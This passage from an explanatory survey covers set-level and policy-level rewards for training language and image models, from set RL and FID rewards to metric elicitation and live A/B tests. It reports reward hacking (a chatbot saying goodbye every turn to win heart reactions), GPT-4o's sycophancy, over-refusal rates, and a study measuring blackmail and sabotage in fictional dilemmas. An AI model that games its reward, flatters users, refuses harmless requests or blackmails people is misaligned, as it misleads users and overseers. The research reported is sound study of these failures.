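Some methods use groups of responses without judging each group as a whole. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a set of accepted responses with a set of rejected ones. When scores are available, it sorts responses into the two sets by whether each one's score is above the average for its prompt.

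### Rewarding the whole set

Set reinforcement learning, which Hamid and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't require the score of a set to be a sum. The policy writes n responses to a prompt independently, a function f scores them together, and training maximises

E( f(x, y₁, …, y_n) )

To estimate the gradient, the algorithm takes the set's score minus the average score of sets for that prompt, b, and multiplies it by the sum of the responses' log-probability gradients:

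(f − b) · Σ ∇ log π(y_i | x)

Every response in the set gets the same signal, f − b.

Suppose the museum's chatbot sends 70% of visitors to the left entrance, and a judge looks at two answers at a time, giving 1 point if they differ and 0 if they match. A "left" answer earns the point 30% of the time, because that is how often its partner is "right", and a "right" answer earns it 70% of the time. Training therefore makes "right" more common until the chatbot gives each answer half the time. A rater who saw one answer at a time would need to know how often the chatbot says "left", but this judge doesn't, because the second answer is a sample of what the chatbot does elsewhere.

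*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same thing happens with any set score. Each response has an implied reward, which is the average score of the sets that contain it when the current policy writes the other responses. Apart from a factor of n, this is the shadow reward from general utilities. The implied reward changes with the policy even though the judge's rule stays fixed.

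When every response in a set gets the same signal, some can seem to get too much or too little credit. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and a set of four scores 1 if at least one response is right. The average set score is 0.59. If exactly one response is right, all four get a signal of 1 − 0.59 = +0.41, including the three wrong ones. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, instead credit each response with the set's score minus the score without that response, f(all responses) − f(all the others). The right response then gets 1 and the wrong ones get 0.

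Tang and colleagues prove that crediting each response separately follows the same gradient on average as giving every response the shared signal, because the amount they subtract from that signal doesn't depend on the response being credited. Hamid and colleagues, however, treat the shared signal as a defining feature of their framework. In the example, the shared signal averages +0.41 for right responses and −0.10 for wrong ones, while separate credit averages 0.51 and 0, so the gap is 0.51 either way. In practice, the two methods differ in noise, since without this subtraction the variance of the shared signal grows in proportion to the number of responses.

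Orney and colleagues reduce the noise by reusing responses. They can form 70 different sets of four from eight responses to a prompt, and each response belongs to 35 of those sets. They give each response the average signal of its sets, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use.

### Results on puzzles and mathematics

Hamid and colleagues used a "polychromic" score, which multiplies a set's average reward by its diversity, measured as the share of responses that differ in approach. Four right responses that all use the same approach score 0, because the rule sets diversity to zero in that case. Two right and two wrong responses with four different approaches score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The wrong responses also get that credit, which keeps the policy trying approaches that haven't worked yet.

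The polychromic agent was tested on small simulated grids of rooms, where it follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". On one group of tasks, it succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% for ordinary PPO and 73.0% for REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. On another group, it was barely ahead of REINFORCE, at 47.0% against 45.4%. The benefit was clearer when agents had many attempts at each task. Agents given ordinary training then solved fewer tasks than the agent from before training, while the polychromic agent solved as many or more at almost every number of attempts.

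In *Poly-EPO*, Orney and colleagues used the polychromic score to train a 4-billion-parameter language model, with a second model sorting solutions to mathematics problems by strategy. This raised pass@k by up to 20%. They also tried GRPO with a bonus for each response whose strategy was rare in its group. By 32 attempts, the model from before training had begun to overtake both this version and plain GRPO. The bonus relied on the same sorting as *Poly-EPO*, so *Poly-EPO*'s improvement came from scoring success and variety together across the set.

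*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) rewards sets of attempts without measuring their diversity. The model writes several attempts at a problem, reads a set of them, and then writes a final solution. The set's reward is the success rate of final solutions written from it, so a wrong attempt can earn credit if it contains a useful idea. SPIRAL reached the same pass@k as GRPO with as little as one eleventh of the attempts. Its accuracy was up to 13.5% higher than GRPO's when models repeatedly combined their own solutions, and about the same with a single attempt.

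SPIRAL argues that Tang and colleagues' approach doesn't suit this task, because the final solution may combine ideas from several attempts. Developers could still subtract the score of the set without a given attempt from the full set's score, but they would have to generate new final solutions for each smaller set.

All three methods reward a set of responses for containing several useful approaches, but none trains a model to give answers in fixed proportions, which is statistically harder.

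### What six answers reveal

If a policy gives "left" and "right" equally often, six answers split 3–3 31% of the time. A policy that says "left" 70% of the time produces a 3–3 split 19% of the time. A rater who sees a 3–3 split therefore learns very little about which policy produced it.

Comparing two sets often fails to identify the more balanced policy. If a rater sees six answers from each policy and picks the more even set, the 50/50 policy wins 48% of the time, the other wins 22%, and the rest are ties. This noise is tolerable in training, which averages over thousands of sets, but it would matter more if a company used a single set to decide whether to release a model.

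More sets don't fix every error, though. Suppose a judge compares the share s of some answer in each set with a target t, and subtracts (s − t)² from the set's reward. If the policy gives that answer with probability p, and each set has n answers, the average penalty is

(p − t)² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term comes from chance variation within sets, and it is smaller for a lopsided policy. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the policy more lopsided than the target. The penalty is lowest when p is (nt − ½)/(n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

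| Target | Share learned with sets of 6 | Sets of 20 | Sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 74% | 71% | 70% |
| 10% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| 5% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

An even split between two answers is the exception, because chance variation pushes equally in both directions. In the hypothetical survey on income inequality, 10% of people would lower taxes on the wealthy. A judge who scored sets of six responses by how close they were to that share would train the chatbot to recommend lower taxes 2% of the time. This resembles the problem with computing F1 on small batches, where averaging over more batches also didn't help.

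A program can correct the error by subtracting an estimate of the chance variation, s(1 − s)/(n − 1), from each set's penalty. Wang and colleagues use a correction of this kind in mIPO. People comparing sets by eye are unlikely to make this correction.

Small sets are nearly useless for judging rarer answers. If an answer should appear once in 1,000 responses, a set of six will include it 0.6% of the time. A judge would need about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 16,000 to tell a rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 with a 5% risk of error either way. Developers need sets for answers that are acceptable but should be rare, such as minority opinions, but not for answers that are harmful in themselves, which a rater can recognise from a single response.

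### Replacing part of a large set

Image generation researchers already judge very large sets of images. Their standard measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), uses a neural network to extract features from each image, then compares the averages and spread of those features between generated images and real photographs. A lower FID is better. Calculating it typically requires 50,000 generated images, far too many to produce for every training step.

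Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, found a cheaper way to train on it:

1. Generate a reference set of 5,000 images.
2. Replace 50 of them with new images of the same kinds of object.
3. Compute the FID of the updated set, and give its negative to all 50 new images as their reward.
4. Repeat with other replacements, and train on the new images with the highest rewards.
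5. Generate a new reference set every ten training steps.

Each reward requires only 50 new images. Replacing 1% of the set changes its score by roughly the sum of the new images' shadow rewards minus the sum of the replaced images' shadow rewards. The method therefore estimates the right policy-dependent reward without calculating it directly.

The same procedure would nearly remove the error that small sets cause. Suppose the museum wants 50% of answers to say "left", but 70% of its 5,000 stored answers do. A new batch of 50 with 30 "left" answers would lower the stored share to 69.9%, while a batch with 40 would raise it to 70.1%. The first batch gets a higher reward because it moves the whole collection towards the target, even though 60% of its own answers say "left". For the answer that should appear 10% of the time, this method would miss the target by less than a hundredth of a percentage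 point, provided the stored answers stayed up to date.

Li and colleagues started with a model that had an FID of 8.30. Training it with a reward model that scored each image separately worsened its FID to 34.26 and filled the images with strange rainbow patterns. Training with the set-level reward instead lowered FID from 8.30 to 5.77. A similar distance based on a different neural network also fell, from 230 to 165, so the improvement didn't come merely from exploiting quirks of the network used in the reward. Replacing batches of 50 images worked better than replacing batches of 100 or 200.

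*Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis, 2026) rewards each image by how much FID would worsen without it. Running averages of recent images' features keep one unusual batch from dominating this reward. Each image is also rewarded for its own quality. FID improved for all three sizes of the main model, from 7.06 to 6.31 for the smallest. But the smallest model's recall, which measures how much of the variety in real photographs it can produce, fell from 0.61 to 0.54, and recall didn't change for the two larger models. A better FID can therefore come from better-looking images without a gain in variety.

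Other methods use a predefined list of groups. *HoloFair* (2026) counts how many of the images for a prompt fall into each demographic category and uses the counts to set each image's reward. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) scores every image for each category, then adds up the highest score in each category across the set. An image earns credit only if it raises one of these maximums. The paper's fairness score rose by 0.22 to 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 for FLUX.1-dev. However, this reward measures whether every group appears, not how often, so a set with five men and one woman can score as high as a set with three of each.

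### Why separate answers can't coordinate

Even a perfectly trained chatbot can't guarantee a 3–3 split if it answers six visitors independently. If it gives one of the two answers with probability p, the chance of a 3–3 split is 20p³(1 − p)³, which is highest when p is 50%, at 31%. An exact split is less likely in larger sets, and with 100 visitors the chance is at most 8%. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) gives the equivalent figure for variety. If a problem has five kinds of solution, five independent attempts will include all five at most 3.84% of the time.

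One solution is to train five policies together and take one response from each. The policies share one language model, but each has its own small set of additional weights. On Sudoku, this raised the share of puzzles solved by at least one of five responses from 74.2% to 80.3%. Giving a single policy five times as many additional weights didn't improve its result.

The improvement depended on using each policy exactly once. When Mahajan and colleagues instead picked one of the five policies at random for each response, results were worse on all four tasks, and on three they were worse than with a single policy. The single policy was also more accurate on most tasks when each model had only one try. The museum could apply the same idea by alternating between two policies, one that always answers "left" and one that always answers "right". That would produce an exact split, but the system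 would have to keep track of which policy to use next.

Another solution is to write all the answers in one response, as Puri and colleagues do. The model can then take the earlier answers into account as it writes each new one. On programming tasks, a list of three programs contained an average of 1.38 correct ones, compared with 0.89 for three separate attempts by a model trained with RLCR, and took about half as many tokens. The goal also becomes a property of a single response, which a rater can score. This works when one person wants several answers, but it can't balance the answers that different people receive.

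### Sets that span several prompts

To compare what Emily and Greg are told, a set has to include answers to both prompts. DPO's algebra allows this if the winning and losing sets answer the same list of prompts, because the Z terms then cancel. But mDPO's score is still a sum of scores for single answers, so, like any fixed per-example reward, it can't favour matching figures unless someone picks the figure first. A set reward can, because f can be 1 when the figures match and 0 when they don't, as in consistency training with paired prompts.

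Balance is more dangerous to judge across prompts. Suppose a set contains one picture of an engineer and one of a nurse, and a judge gives 1 point if the set shows one man and one woman. A model that chooses each person's gender by an independent coin flip earns the point half the time, while a model that always draws male engineers and female nurses earns it every time. Training on this reward would teach the stereotype, because assigning a fixed gender to each profession guarantees a balanced set.

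Adding more occupations wouldn't solve this, because a set with one picture for each of 50 occupations could show 25 men and 25 women while following every stereotype. The judge therefore has to see several pictures of each occupation and score each occupation's split separately. Even with ten occupations and six pictures of each, the judge has to look at 60 pictures for one judgment.

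## Judging whole policies

A table of counts lets a person judge thousands of answers together without having to remember each one. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) uses such tables to find out what a person wants from a classifier. A doctor, for example, might see how many cancers each of two diagnostic programs misses and how many healthy patients each one flags, then pick the program she would rather use. From a series of these choices, an algorithm can work out how many false alarms she would accept to avoid one missed cancer.

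This method is called metric elicitation. The doctor never has to name a number, which helps because people are often inaccurate when they make absolute judgments.

### Four comparisons

Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 answers, and a second model estimates each draft's chance of being wrong. For simplicity, assume these estimates are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The chatbot withholds every draft whose estimate is above a threshold t, so it shows users 500t² wrong answers and withholds 500(1 − t)² right ones. At a threshold of 30%, it shows 45 wrong answers and withholds 245 right ones.

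Priya, who runs the service, feels that showing a wrong answer is five times as bad as withholding a right one, though she has never put a number on it. The developers show her four pairs of policies. Each cell gives the number of wrong answers shown, then the number of right answers withheld.

| Comparison | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Priya prefers | One wrong answer shown is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
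| 1 | 45, 245 | 245, 45 | Policy 1 | More than 1 right answer withheld |
| 2 | 5, 405 | 80, 180 | Policy 1 | More than 3 |
| 3 | 5, 405 | 20, 320 | Policy 2 | Less than 5.7 |
| 4 | 5, 405 | 45, 245 | Policy 1 | More than 4 |

In the second comparison, Policy 1 shows 75 fewer wrong answers but withholds 225 more right ones. Priya accepts that, so she must consider showing a wrong answer more than three times as bad as withholding a right one. In the third, Policy 1 shows 15 fewer wrong answers but withholds 85 more right ones, which is too many for her.

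After four comparisons, the developers know that her exchange rate is between 4 and 5.7, which puts the best threshold between 15% and 20%. They can then use an ordinary per-example score that deducts about five points for showing a wrong answer and one for withholding a right one. They could not have learned that ratio by marking single drafts as right or wrong.

### Why a short search is enough

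We can plot each policy as a point on a chart, with the share of drafts that are wrong and withheld on one axis and the share that are right and shown on the other. Choosing between two policies by coin flip gives a point halfway between theirs, because both shares are decomposable. The achievable points therefore form a convex region, meaning one without dents. For anyone who wants both shares to be high, the best policy lies on the region's upper edge, and each point on that edge is a policy with a single threshold.

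If someone trades the two errors at a constant rate, as Priya does, the policies they consider equally good lie on a straight line. Priya's favourite policy is the point where the best of these lines touches the edge, and the line's slope gives her exchange rate. Policies along the edge get better up to that point and worse after it, so a search along the edge can't get stuck at a local optimum.

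The algorithm places five policies along the edge, asks for four comparisons between neighbours, keeps the half that contains the peak, and repeats the process on that half. Priya's run was quicker because it assumed that her exchange rate was constant, while the general algorithm assumes only a single peak. The number of comparisons grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the desired precision, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate. Finding the slope to within about one degree takes seven rounds, or 28 comparisons. In tests with simulated people, the algorithm recovered the weights of eight measures to within 0.01.

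Real people make mistakes, especially when two policies are almost equally good. On Priya's scale of five points and one, the policies in the third comparison received 430 and 420 penalty points. If she had picked the worse one, the developers would have concluded that her rate was above 5.7.

The best policy has a penalty of 417 points, and every threshold from 7% to 27% adds at most 30 points to that. If Priya can't notice a difference of 30 points, all of these thresholds could look equally good to her, even though they correspond to exchange rates from 14 down to 2.75. To halve that range of thresholds, she would have to notice differences a quarter as large. Hiranandani and colleagues prove more generally that the error in the recovered weights grows at most with the square root of the difference a person can overlook.

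### Ratios and groups

A ratio such as F1 is harder to recover. An ordinary score with the right penalty for false alarms has the same best policy as F1, so finding the best policy doesn't show which of the two a person has in mind. The algorithm runs a second search, for the policy the person likes least. The slopes at the best and worst policies, together with a computer search that needs no further answers from the person, determine the ratio.

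The recovered weights can still be far from the true ones. In one test on real data, the true measure put 80% of its numerator's weight on correctly flagged items, but the recovered measure put only 23% there. Even so, the recovered measure stayed close to a fixed multiple of the true one along the upper edge. That may be good enough for choosing a threshold, but the weights aren't a reliable guide to the person's values.

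*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the method to group fairness, using a table that lists error rates for each group. The lender from the loan example could show a panel one policy that errs in 21% of cases with a 30-point gap in approval rates, and another that errs in 24% with no gap. A panel that prefers the second would accept at least one extra error per 100 applicants to close ten points of the gap. A measure that penalizes such gaps changes slope wherever a gap changes sign, so the algorithm searches each straight piece separately. The number of comparisons grows only linearly with the size of the problem.

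This at least offers a way to ask people how large a gap they would accept, which can't be settled mathematically. But there is little evidence about how well real people answer. The thesis reports that a user study on cancer diagnosis recovered users' preferred measures, but describes the study as preliminary and meant mainly to test the assumptions and the interface.

### What a chatbot would need

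Unlike a yes-or-no classifier, a chatbot has no natural error table, so its developers have to decide what to count. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this for a social chatbot that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over 15 versions, they tracked a dozen statistics, including how often the chatbot refused harmless requests, lectured users or used emojis. They counted some of these with simple rules and others with a language model as judge. They used the counts to catch problems, but similar counts could fill the table that a person compares.

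However, a judge's errors can distort the measured rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unnecessary refusals and wrongly flags 2% of other answers. If a new policy cuts the true rate of unnecessary refusals from 5% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 6.4% to 2.9%. Developers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates and those rates are the same for both policies. Training against the judge makes the rates less likely to be the same, because the policy may learn to word refusals in ways the judge misses.

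The counts also depend on the prompts. Meta's last version wrongly refused about 20% of the time on prompts from internal testing, but less than 5% of the time on prompts from users. Someone comparing two versions needs to know which prompts the table covers, and might reasonably prefer a different version for each set.

The biggest obstacle is probably a shortage of policies to compare. Once a classifier has estimated its probabilities, every threshold gives another policy without further training, whereas each new version of a chatbot takes a training run. With a dozen statistics there are 11 exchange rates to find, and halving the range of each one seven times takes at least 77 yes-or-no answers. Meta's 15 versions form 105 pairs, but many of the answers would follow from the others, and a complete ranking contains only as much information as about 40 yes-or-no answers. Developers could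 create more candidates without training another model by drawing several answers from one model and picking among them with different weights, although these candidates would resemble each other.

The last step is to turn the recovered measure into a reward. If each statistic is an average of per-response scores, the reward is the sum of those scores, each multiplied by its recovered weight. For example, if people's choices show that they would give up one point of average helpfulness to reduce the salary gap by $1,000, that trade-off sets the weight on the salary-gap score described earlier. The reward is policy-dependent because the score's sign has to flip whenever the gap reverses. Hiranandani uses a similar method to set the weights on a classifier's training examples, but with a program scoring each classifier instead of people comparing them.

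### Live tests with users

Companies already compare whole models in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions and compare how the two groups behave. Hiranandani and colleagues treat this as a case of their method in which the entire user population acts as the judge. But each user reacts only to their own conversations, and the company adds up the reactions, so such a test compares whole policies by a decomposable measure. If Emily and Greg both give their salary advice a thumbs up, the test records two satisfied users but not any gap between the advice they received.

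A live test could detect crowding at the museum, since visitors stuck in a queue would complain. But if only 10% of visitors got the new policy, the queues would depend mostly on what the chatbot told the other 90%.

Nie and colleagues gave the new and old versions 10% of traffic each for a week. They measured engagement breadth (the average share of periods in which a user was active) and engagement depth (the average amount of engagement per active user). Seven of the eight versions tested this way after the public launch had positive results, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

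Depth is a ratio of averages, so it isn't decomposable, and it can rise because light users leave. If half the users send one message a day and the other half send nine, the average is five. A version that drove away all the light users would raise it to nine. Meta would notice because breadth would fall, but neither metric measures whether the conversations did users any good.

The team couldn't train on these results directly, because an A/B test gives one result for a whole model and doesn't show which responses to change. Instead, it used reward models trained mainly on annotators' choices between single responses, and used live tests to choose between versions and training methods. In one such test, GRPO outperformed an online form of DPO by 1.5% in breadth.

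The reward models' scores sometimes did not match the results of the live tests. The reward model built on user traffic scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, while the one built on internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model.

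*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training another Meta chatbot on users' reactions. The reward model predicts whether a response will get a heart emoji, which happens for about one message in 1,000. Across ten earlier models, the average score it gave each model's responses to a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. A per-example score could predict how models compared this well because the rate of heart reactions is itself an average over single responses.

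None of those ten models had been trained on the score. When Han and colleagues gave it a large weight in training, heart reactions rose by 28%, but the helpfulness score fell by 16% and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

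Comparing models on rare events also takes a lot of traffic. A smaller weight raised heart reactions by 9.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7% to 18.7%, even with a million prompts for each version.

A model can also do well in a live test because of a fault that should have prevented its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 did well in A/B tests and looked good in the company's other evaluations. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

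The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Metric elicitation would also have missed sycophancy if the table of metrics had no column for it. People couldn't have chosen a model for being less sycophantic, and the thumbs-up column might have led them to choose the more sycophantic one.

### Stating the goal in words

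Written instructions can cover things that nobody has thought to count. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

The constitution's example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of the 1,000 senders are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. For some tasks, the possible harm is so great that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. For others, the possible harm is so small that Claude can help even if most senders have bad intentions.

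This is good advice, but the goal behind it is decomposable. All 1,000 users sent the same prompt, so a response's value is its average benefit to them, which is a fixed score for that prompt and response. Emily and Greg, however, sent different prompts. Claude could imagine the salary question under 1,000 different names and look for a figure that suits them all, but it might still settle on $150,000 for Emily and $156,000 for Greg, and neither conversation contains the other's figure.

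The constitution also lists "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values Claude should weigh, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest salary gap in the audit by Born and colleagues. This doesn't prove the words had no effect, because the audit didn't include a version of the model trained without them. Anthropic acknowledges in the introduction to the online edition of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

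Instructions can be enough when they fix a probability in advance. The museum could tell its chatbot to recommend each entrance half the time, and the chatbot wouldn't need to know what it had told anyone else. It would have to choose at random, though, and language models do that poorly, as the model that kept choosing 7 showed. A program could make the random choice for it.

But suppose the museum wants equal numbers of people at each entrance, and 30% of visitors go left whatever the chatbot tells them. The chatbot should then recommend the left entrance only 29% of the time. It couldn't work out that number by reasoning within one conversation, because the number depends on what visitors do.

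### Learning reasons and learning rates

Anthropic explains its reasons to Claude rather than only listing rules because it believes models need to understand those reasons to use good judgment in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways of doing this. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and used fictional dilemmas in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

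| Training examples | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 15% |
| Claude resists them and reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test but did best, reaching 1% with only 3 million tokens. The examples with ethical reasoning needed about 85 million tokens to do the same. Advice also gave the best overall result in a broader audit of misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

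The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. To get the responses with ethical reasoning, the team gave the model extra instructions to be transparent and leave final decisions to humans, then removed those instructions before training. The responses may therefore have differed in more than their explanations. The quality of the responses also mattered a lot. The misconduct rate was 1% when Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution and 19% when the team skipped that step.

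These results are encouraging if the goal is for a model to treat like cases alike. A model that understands why a name shouldn't affect salary advice might also ignore names in requests it wasn't trained on, although Kutasov and colleagues didn't test that. But the experiments measured how often models did things they should never do, such as blackmail, which a reader can recognise in one transcript. None tested whether a model can do something acceptable in the right proportion.

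Teaching a model the reasons for equal treatment is no substitute for measuring whether it treats people equally. A model may fully accept that men and women should be given the same figures and still give women lower ones. Each conversation usually contains only one figure, so the difference is visible only when conversations are compared. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning.

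Developers could put the measurement in the prompt. If the museum's prompt included the fact that 62% of the last 100 visitors went left, the chatbot could favour the right entrance. But if 100 conversations start before that number is updated and the chatbot recommends the right entrance in all of them, the queue will move there. The instruction therefore has to specify how strongly to favour one entrance, and the museum can only find the right strength by measuring how visitors split between the entrances.
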